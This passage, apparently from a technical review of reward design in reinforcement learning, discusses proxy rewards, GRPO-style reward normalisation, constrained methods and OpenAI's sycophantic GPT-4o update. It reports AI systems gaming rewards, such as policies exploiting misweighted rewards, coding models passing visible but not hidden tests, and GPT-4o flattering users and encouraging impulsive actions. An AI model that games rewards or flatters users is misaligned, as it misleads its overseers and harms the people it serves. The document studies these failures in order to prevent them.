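### Why a wrong weight can stay harmless

A wrong weight does no harm if the same policy still scores highest. Suppose a car can drive carefully, earning 5 points for progress with 1 lane change, or weave through traffic, earning 8 points with 10 lane changes. The designer's intended penalty is 1 point per lane change.

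| Penalty per lane change | Careful driving | Weaving | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (true reward) | 4 | −2 | Careful driving |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | Careful driving |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 7 | Weaving |

Careful driving earns the highest proxy reward until the penalty weight drops below a third of its correct value. At a weight of 0.1, the result depends on the learner. If a small network can't control the car well enough to weave, it drives carefully and earns a true reward of 4. A larger network that learns to weave raises the proxy reward from 4.9 to 7 but lowers the true reward from 4 to −2. Good behaviour from a weak learner is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right.

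*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found a similarly wide safe range for simulated arm movements. When the reward had no effort penalty, the weight on distance to the target could vary by a factor of 1,000 with hardly any effect. When the reward included an effort penalty, weighting that penalty too heavily made the arm fail the task.

### Correlation and detection

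Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes per policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest, and found reward hacking even where the correlation was clearly positive. Correlations were lower after training but mostly still high, and only the merge task with average speed as the proxy had a negative one. The check is still somewhat useful, since the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most.

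*Correlated Proxies* (2024) retested the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks and two others, and found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under an ordinary starting policy in all five. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, explain that this gives limited protection because the correlation covers only situations that the starting policy visits. In other situations, which a stronger learner is more likely to reach, the two rewards can differ without limit.

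Even within familiar situations, a proxy that separates success from failure can encourage one kind of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from a reward model that scores what it sees. A robot told to open the middle drawer might open the wrong one and still get a fairly good score. With a common training method that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the ideal new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

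old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger change. The following scores are invented, with β = 0.3.

| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the right drawer | 0.9 | 20% | 70% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.6 | 10% | 13% |
| Opens nothing | 0.1 | 70% | 17% |

The success rate more than triples and the reward model still scores success highest, so both usual checks pass. But the robot opens the wrong drawer more often than before. Logging that failure separately would show the increase.

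Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that behaves acceptably. The table shows how often a detector would give a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure how much two probability distributions differ.

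| Misweighted reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Lane bottleneck | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The two averaged measures did much worse, at 52.7% and 55.4%, when average speed replaced commute time. But the good results come from very few policies. With three acceptable policies in the merge set, 81.0% means ranking 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

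Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. On the merge set, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as labeling every policy problematic. On the bottleneck set, labeling every policy problematic scores 0.857. The two averaged measures score 0.900, and the third only matches the 0.857. The detectors may still rank policies usefully, but these F-1 scores give little reason to trust them to flag problematic ones.

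The same data give another reason to doubt the count of harmful misweightings. Pan and colleagues count only one misweighted traffic reward as harmful, but most policies in both sets are labeled problematic. Both sets may use the lane-change reward, or the labels may be stricter than the count, since one researcher assigned them by comparing policies with each other.

### Do stronger systems exploit rewards more?

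Recent tests of language models don't show a simple rise in reward hacking, though Pan and colleagues expected it to become more pronounced as models grew. In *SpecBench* (2026), both weak and strong coding models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests was smaller but never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but found no significant trend over time across all models. It could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks.

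These benchmarks compare finished models that differ in much more than size, so they don't repeat Pan and colleagues' experiment. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer by comparing model sizes under different reward designs. Larger models hacked less, but even with the better reward and clean data, the 32-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

The results are compatible if the effect of a stronger learner depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. In the merge simulation, only the larger networks learned to increase their reward by stopping a car. In coding, fitting the visible tests is often easier than building software that works, so a more capable model needs the shortcut less. A better learner would also give up the shortcut of the +5 pit, but not the +20 pit.

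The coding results therefore don't show that a sufficiently strong learner is safe with a wrong reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a capable enough agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward, while an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can still benefit from the proxy. This mathematical result concerns an idealised agent and doesn't predict when a particular robot or language model would become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

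### Rewards tuned to one learner

Learners also differ in ways other than strength, as the survival-bonus experiments suggested. Practitioners who design a reward by trial and error, as nearly all those in the earlier survey did, judge it by the results they get with the learner they are using. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether such rewards still work with a different learner.

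Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by true score. Changing the discount factor or learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. With one reward, the agent stayed fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. Across four algorithms and 107 rewards, the highest correlation between two algorithms' rankings was 0.25, for PPO and A2C, which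 are both policy-gradient methods.

These scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agent learned. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the final policies differed as much. Averages over only ten runs are also noisy, which would lower the correlations, although the most extreme differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated those comparisons with many more runs.

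Language models can also respond differently to the same kind of reweighting. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 3:1:1 weighting made a Llama 3.1 model collapse into similar, mostly rule-breaking outputs. Weighted rewards partly steered a Qwen model as intended but also had side effects.

Automated tuning has the same weakness. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a search program to choose a reward that helped PPO agents solve a puzzle with a key and a locked door. Their average success rate during training was 0.829. After Metoyer added a free action that reset the agent's simulated needs, agents trained from scratch on the same reward averaged 0.136. That action was not available during the search, so the search could not rule out rewards that agents could exploit by using it.

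### Judging steps when the learner adds them up

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, spend an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and settings for Hungry Thirsty. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, tuning it too closely to their own learner. Booth and colleagues counted a submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier reward from the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not rerun the person's own algorithm for this test, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen a worse reward.

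More seriously, 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted rewards that did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in at least some layouts. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of these needs, and −0.05 for having both. An agent can earn about 0.5 per step under these rewards by staying at the water and never eating, even though their order looks sensible. Whether eating earns more reward depends on how long the walk to the food is. The table shows an average trip in which the agent leaves the water, eats until it gets thirsty and then returns, turning back early if it gets thirsty before reaching the food. It ignores discounting and the time spent drinking.

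| Distance to food | Steps walking out | Steps eating | Steps walking back | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 2.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 9 steps | 6.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.41 |

At 3 steps, the trip beats the 0.5 for staying at the water. At 9 steps it doesn't, so the best policy leaves the agent hungry. The participant had ranked the four situations sensibly, but the learner adds up the rewards at every step. The driving rewards that favoured crashing over staying parked also look different when we add them up over a whole drive.

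In the study, 83% of participants set rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Two later studies gave designers a score for how well their reward's totals agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of behaviours. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and the score increased their success rate by 41%.

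In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight Lunar Lander weights themselves. Everyone could see each behaviour's total reward, but only six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The published mean and standard error for the group of five are what we would get if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. People who saw the score also did only slightly less tuning, changing their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't see it.

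## What happens when several rewards are combined in language-model training?

Designers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often want to reward several things. For maths problems, they might give 1 each for a correct final answer, the required format and staying under a length limit. For open-ended requests, they might add the score of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. The prompt acts as the state and the whole answer usually counts as one action, so all the rewards arrive together at the end. Timing and discounting therefore matter much less than for a robot, but normalisation matters more.

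A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16, and the program adds up each answer's rewards. It then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (answer's total reward − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO has no critic, so there are no component values to inspect, although the program can still log each reward separately.

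### How the reward with the largest spread takes over

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. The first two are correct but long, and the last two are short but wrong. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, brevity earns a separate reward of up to 10, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Length score | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
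| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.24 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.24 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary sum, GRPO makes both wrong answers more likely and both correct answers less likely. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a formula that explains why. Subtracting the average and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so each reward is as strongly correlated with the advantage as it is with the total. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total, then

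correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + its covariances with the other rewards) / (σᵢσ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ / σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost completely determines what the model learns. Differences in spread cause the same problem in control tasks, but in language-model training it arises separately for each prompt. In the table, the standard deviation is 4.12 for the length score and 0.5 for correctness. The correlation with the advantage is almost exactly 1 for length and −0.96 for correctness.

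The last column shows the total after dividing each reward by its own standard deviation. For this group, that gives the same ranking as weighting correctness by 8.25, the ratio of the two standard deviations, so giving every reward the same spread is also a choice of weights. A correct answer now ranks first, but wrong answer 4 still ranks above correct answer 1. Ranking both correct answers above the wrong ones would require a weight above 1.21 on normalised correctness.

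### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues use this separate normalisation in their method, MO-GRPO. They tested it by training models to translate English with two rewards, one for readability and one for accuracy, which they measured with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. When they used GRPO instead to train a small Llama model to translate into Japanese, the model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it wrote simple English rather than Japanese.

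The same thing happened with Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation still left 70.7% of outputs not in Chinese. This makes sense because the division happens after the rewards have been added, so it can't change how the answers rank.

Besides normalisation, a large penalty for text that was not Chinese also worked. When Ichihara and colleagues added one, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2% and MO-GRPO's to 0.6%. In another test, on Japanese, they prevented the failure by estimating each reward's average and spread once from older data and keeping them fixed. So a sensible scale probably matters more than recalculating it for every group, though they warn that the right scale differs between kinds of text.

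Their results are less clear when the rewards conflict. In an instruction-following test, a reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and a second reward gave higher scores to answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome for conflicting rewards, but a model that had learned nothing would have produced similar scores. Separately normalised rewards can nearly cancel, as they do in the last column of the table, leaving the model little to learn from.

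Normalising each reward separately also cancels any weight the designer has already applied to it. Multiplying the length score by 0.1 would leave the advantages unchanged, just as doubling every weight does with PPO's rescaled advantages. To have an effect, weights must be applied after normalisation, and MO-GRPO as tested has none. Ichihara and colleagues list this as a limitation for cases where, for example, safety matters more than style.

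### GDPO and rewards that are easy to earn

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward in the same way but applies the designer's weights afterwards. It then normalises the weighted sum across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO addresses a different problem with GRPO. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so earning both rewards has a stronger effect.

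Tool calling requires a model to request the right function in the right format. Averaged over five training runs on this task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. Its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When trained using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

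Even with GDPO, changing a reward's weight did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Their explanation is that a model can learn to write shorter answers much more easily than it can learn to solve harder problems.

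GRPO's formula suggests another reason. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, only their length rewards differ, and normalisation cancels any change to the length weight. GDPO preserves the effect of a smaller length weight in such a group, but the correctness reward does nothing there to offset the length reward, so the model can still learn to write short wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues got better results by paying the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

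| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. The conditional reward gives nothing for a short wrong answer, and changing the length weight had a steadier effect with it. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the model's accuracy before training, by 2.3 points. That is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, though each score averages 16 attempts per problem. The reduction in length is much larger and therefore more convincing.

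Later comparisons only partly support GDPO's advantage over GRPO. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, also trained a small Qwen model on tool calling. On new prompts, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO 0.397 with three rewards, but GRPO's results varied widely. With two rewards, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 0.479 to 0.474, and with four rewards the methods were almost level. GDPO is a reasonable default when rewards have very different spreads, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally produces a better model.

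### When tiny differences count in full

Normalising each reward separately can greatly magnify one that hardly varies, as with the Humanoid's contact cost earlier. Suppose four answers get length scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. After normalisation, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If one answer were correct and three were wrong, the correctness reward would give the same numbers. With equal weights, a difference of 0.01 in length score therefore counts as much as being the only correct answer.

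Olaleye and colleagues note that this could happen in their tool-calling experiments. Among answers that earned any accuracy reward, the length reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. If all four answers to a prompt earned some accuracy reward, GDPO would scale these small differences up to the size of large ones. They suggest that this may have wasted part of GDPO's training on noise, but they did not test the explanation separately.

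A designer could avoid the problem by measuring the spread across the whole batch, where some answers earn nothing and the standard deviation is much larger. But batch-level normalisation compares answers to easy prompts with answers to hard ones, so an ordinary answer to an easy prompt can get a positive advantage. Olaleye and colleagues found weak evidence that this change made training with two rewards worse.

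### Changing the size of an update but not its order

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that divides it. GRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all variances and covariances, and a reward with a large scale can dominate that sum. In the paper's invented example with a group of four answers, one of three rewards accounts for 91.1% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale.

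CorrGRPO can't correct a group in which the wrong answers rank first. Hu and colleagues show that it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages for a prompt by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. In the example with four maths answers, it would make the error worse. Correctness and length have a correlation of −0.97 there, so the new divisor is very small and the advantages become about −18.4, −10.2, 10.2 and 18.4. The push towards the wrong answers is then 15 times as strong as under GRPO, unless the training code limits the size of updates.

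CorrGRPO nevertheless performed well in the reported experiments. Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train Qwen models of four sizes to write programs. The rewards included ones for valid syntax, passing all the tests and running quickly. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate on four benchmarks at every model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

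They also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On AgentDojo, a test of this ability, the 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% with GRPO to 89.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

Since the order of answers to each prompt doesn't change, any gains must come from how much each prompt counts or from the overall size of the updates. Hu and colleagues suggest that their method helps the model try varied answers for longer. That could be useful, but it differs from giving a neglected reward more influence over which answer is ranked higher.

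### Correlated rewards counted twice

Normalising each reward separately gives the rewards equal spreads but does not remove the overlap between them. Hu and colleagues' programming task gives separate rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing the tests, and each stage depends on the one before. A program with invalid syntax therefore misses all four rewards for a single mistake.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, format 0.5 and length 0.3. If format and length always rise and fall together, their normalised values are identical, and they act as one reward with a weight of 0.8. Olaleye and colleagues try to prevent this by whitening the rewards, which means transforming them into uncorrelated quantities that stay as close as possible to the originals. They then apply the designer's weights to those quantities.

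Whether this is a correction depends on what the designer meant by the weights. A designer who wants to give 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length, however often they occur together, has no double counting to fix. Whitening suits a designer who wants length to count for 0.3 only where it adds something the other rewards don't already measure. Olaleye and colleagues choose the second interpretation and acknowledge that the first is possible.

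Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the second reward when

correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

If the correctness reward has a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.3, whitening gives the format reward a negative multiplier once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the multipliers are 2.94 for the normalised correctness reward and −2.01 for the normalised format reward, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than a correct answer in the right format.

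Olaleye and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on school maths problems. The format reward depended on the answer being correct, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. The separate format curve then showed the average format reward falling from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy kept rising. The program could still find a correct answer without the required wording, so the model lost nothing by dropping it.

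In tool calling with three rewards, whitening combined with batch-level normalisation gave 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, and with four rewards it gave 3.9% more. But accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower with three rewards, which could be chance, and about 0.03 lower with four, though only two runs per method had scores. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving accuracy on new prompts. They advise merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, which is simpler and avoids the sign reversal.

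### Rewards that are already nearly full

A reward can keep a large effective weight after the model has learned to earn almost all of it. If 95% of answers have the right format, some groups will still contain a badly formatted answer, and separate normalisation gives that difference full size. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of each reward as its average approaches the maximum:

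adjusted weight = written weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward in the batch, scaled from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (the maximum), and γ sets how strongly the method reacts to s. At γ = 1, a format reward with s = 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward with s = 0.40 keeps 60%. If the two rewards were assigned equal weights, correctness now has 12 times the weight of format.

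Wang and colleagues compared this method with GDPO on five maths benchmarks in three settings. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but it exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. Each setting had only one training run per method, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

They ran a more careful comparison, with several training runs for each method, on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with rewards for correctness and brevity.

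| Training | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Accuracy on AIME | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

The adjusted weights recovered the average accuracy that GRPO and GDPO lost, with answers less than half as long as the untrained model's. But accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, a loss that doesn't show in the average because other benchmarks improved enough to offset it. A designer who mainly cares about difficult problems might prefer the untrained model, despite its longer answers.

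The method assumes that a reward below its maximum can still increase. This assumption can fail, as it does for Olaleye and colleagues' length reward. That reward reaches its maximum of 1 at 512 words, but their answers were limited to 128 tokens, so it could never rise much above 0.76. If every answer scored about 0.7, the formula would leave the length reward with 30% of its weight at γ = 1, even though the model could hardly raise that reward any further. Normalisation within groups would still magnify the small differences that remained.

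Wang and colleagues also warn that their method does not protect a reward the model has already learned to earn. If correctness and brevity conflict, a lower weight on brevity can let answers grow longer again. The weight rises again as the average brevity reward falls, but the model may lose some of its earlier progress first.

### Reward models with shared blind spots

Overlap is harder to find when the rewards come from reward models instead of simple checks. A designer can see that a program has to compile before it can run, but two networks trained on similar human judgements may both give higher scores to long or flattering answers, though no one intended it. Olaleye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward models trained on similar data shared errors. When they do, a second model adds less independent evidence than its weight suggests.

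In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues studied constrained training with several reward models. As Olaleye and colleagues summarise the work, it found that the correlation between the component reward models affects where overoptimisation begins, the point after which higher scores no longer bring better answers. So a designer can't safely set a stopping point for each reward model by testing it alone.

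Balancing the rewards doesn't help if none of them measures what the designer wants. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without correct answers to check against. One reward measured how many of the model's answers to a problem agreed, and the other how confident the model was in each word. When they added these rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten.

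Joarder and colleagues therefore normalised the two rewards separately. Training was more stable, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 steps unless they added another penalty, which limited changes to a small share of its word choices. A model can be confident and consistent in a wrong answer, so neither reward could reliably detect that failure.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

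The best-known case of an added reward going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer training data, among other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

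Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Under GRPO, if the new reward has the same spread as the old total and is uncorrelated with it, the old total's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. OpenAI did not name its algorithm in its post, so this only illustrates how such dilution could happen.

OpenAI's post shows that the company added the user-feedback reward, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that OpenAI considered the balance of rewards a likely cause. It does not show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may each have contributed. The post gives no reward weights or component scores, and no results from a model trained with every change except the new reward.

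Some outside accounts go further than the post, which says only that OpenAI added a reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, says that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction. OpenAI's first account, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but it doesn't say how the company set the weights either.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well on both the reward and the trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched the update because of the positive user results. It later called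 this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

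## What can replace hand-picked weights?

When a new reward upsets the balance between the old ones, as OpenAI thought had happened with GPT-4o, the usual response is to change the weights and train again. In several other methods, the designer sets a limit, gives a ranking or chooses between finished policies instead of picking weights. The trade-off between components remains, but a designer may find it easier to say how often a robot is allowed to fall than how large the penalty for a fall should be.

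### Limits with weights that adjust themselves

Some components are requirements. For example, a designer may need a robot to drag its feet only rarely, without caring exactly how rarely. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps one main reward and sets a limit for each requirement, such as a maximum amount of foot dragging. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within every limit.

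Lagrangian methods, a common way of doing this, give each cost a weight λ and keep changing it during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

η sets the size of each change to λ. Between changes, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, the main reward minus λ times the cost. Suppose the robot may drag its feet on at most 10% of steps, η is 5, and λ starts at 0.

| Update | Steps with dragging | Amount over the limit | λ before | λ after |
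| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | +0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 18% | +0.08 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8% | −0.02 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If λ settles at about 1.35, that is the weight on dragging that the limit implies. A designer who logs λ can therefore see that allowing one more percentage point of dragging would gain roughly 0.0135 of reward per step. If λ keeps climbing, the robot may need more time to learn the behaviour, or there may be no policy that meets the limit.

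*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) measured how hard it is to find suitable weights by hand. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having some energy left 99% of the time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

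| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and reached the goal well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The search used a coarse grid and trained one agent per combination, so weights that meet all three requirements may still exist. But few designers could do many more than 343 runs. These hand-tuning results don't by themselves show that automatic weights would succeed.

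Roy and colleagues make the limits easier to choose by using costs that are 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with the event, so the designer can set a limit such as "at most 1%" without knowing the scale of any quantity. With a cost like squared torque, it is hard to guess whether a limit of 0.5 or 50 is reasonable. They mention earlier researchers who had to train without constraints first to find a reasonable limit.

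A behaviour that takes a long time to learn can push its weight so high that training becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the weights so that they and the main reward's weight add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The z values rise and fall as λ did before, and a₀ is a constant for the main reward. When three limits are broken, with a₀ = 0 and every z at 2, each cost gets a weight of 0.32 and the main reward gets only 0.04, so the agent learns very little about its task. Their remedy is to make task success another requirement with its own adjustable weight, which means the designer also has to choose a success rate.

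Limits have two other drawbacks. The first is that they don't reward improvement once the learner has met them. A robot that drags its feet on 9.9% of steps meets a 10% limit just as well as one that never drags them. This is fine for foot dragging, but a 1% limit on collisions wouldn't reward a car for cutting its rate from 0.9% to 0.1%.

The second is that the limit usually applies to an average over episodes. Suppose the limit requires at least 4 on component 2, and the available policies are the earlier ones with returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The (4, 4) policy meets this limit in every episode, but no weighted sum selects it, so changing the weight during training only makes the learner switch between the other two. Using the first policy in 60% of episodes and the third in 40% gives an average of (6, 4). This average meets the limit, even though 60% of episodes return 0 on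 component 2.

### Limits on seven legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used constraints to reduce the work of tuning rewards for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They say designing and tuning the usual ten or more reward terms often takes several months. Their controllers used three reward terms and more than ten constraints, and they report having to retune only one reward weight. They tested the controllers on difficult terrain in simulation and on real robots.

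Their method uses a logarithmic barrier instead of a rising λ. It adds a multiple of log(limit − cost) to the objective. Ignoring the multiple, this term lowers the objective at a rate of 1 / (limit − cost) as the cost rises. With a limit of 10, the rate is 0.2 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 9 and 10 at a cost of 9.9. The cost's effective weight therefore increases by a factor of 50 as the robot's cost goes from 5 to 9.9.

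The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot will exceed most of its limits. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the limits to the current policy's performance and guide the policy towards the required limits. They also train one critic with a separate output for each cost, much as SAC-D does for reward components.

Many of the limits, such as a joint's maximum angle, have a physical meaning, and a program can read some of them from the robot's description file. This is an advantage over weights, which often need retuning when the robot changes. But somebody still had to choose more than ten constraints, so counting only the retuned weights underestimates the work.

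Some constraints also reflect the designer's taste. Kim and colleagues give the example of requiring a trot, which a designer could apply to a four-legged robot of any size. But in the energy experiments described earlier, the most efficient gait changed with speed, so requiring a trot could exclude a more efficient gait.

### Priority orders

Two limits can also conflict. If no policy meets both, a Lagrangian method has no solution to find and no rule for which limit to relax. Lexicographic methods supply that rule by ranking the limits in order of priority. The name comes from alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters are the same.

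For the Humanoid, the order might be survival, then forward speed, then control cost. This sets an infinite exchange rate, since no gain in speed can make up for any loss of survival. Putting survival first makes sense because the survival bonus has a maximum. Every policy that never falls gets the full bonus, and speed then decides between them. The control cost would matter only between equally fast policies, so the order, taken literally, selects the fastest gait that never falls, however much effort it takes.

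Designers can relax this with a tolerance ε, which lets a policy lose up to ε on a higher priority to improve a lower one. But ε is another number they have to choose, in the units of the higher-priority component.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies priorities to each policy update. It calculates a separate gradient for each component, then finds the direction closest to the lowest-priority gradient among those that don't make any higher priority worse.

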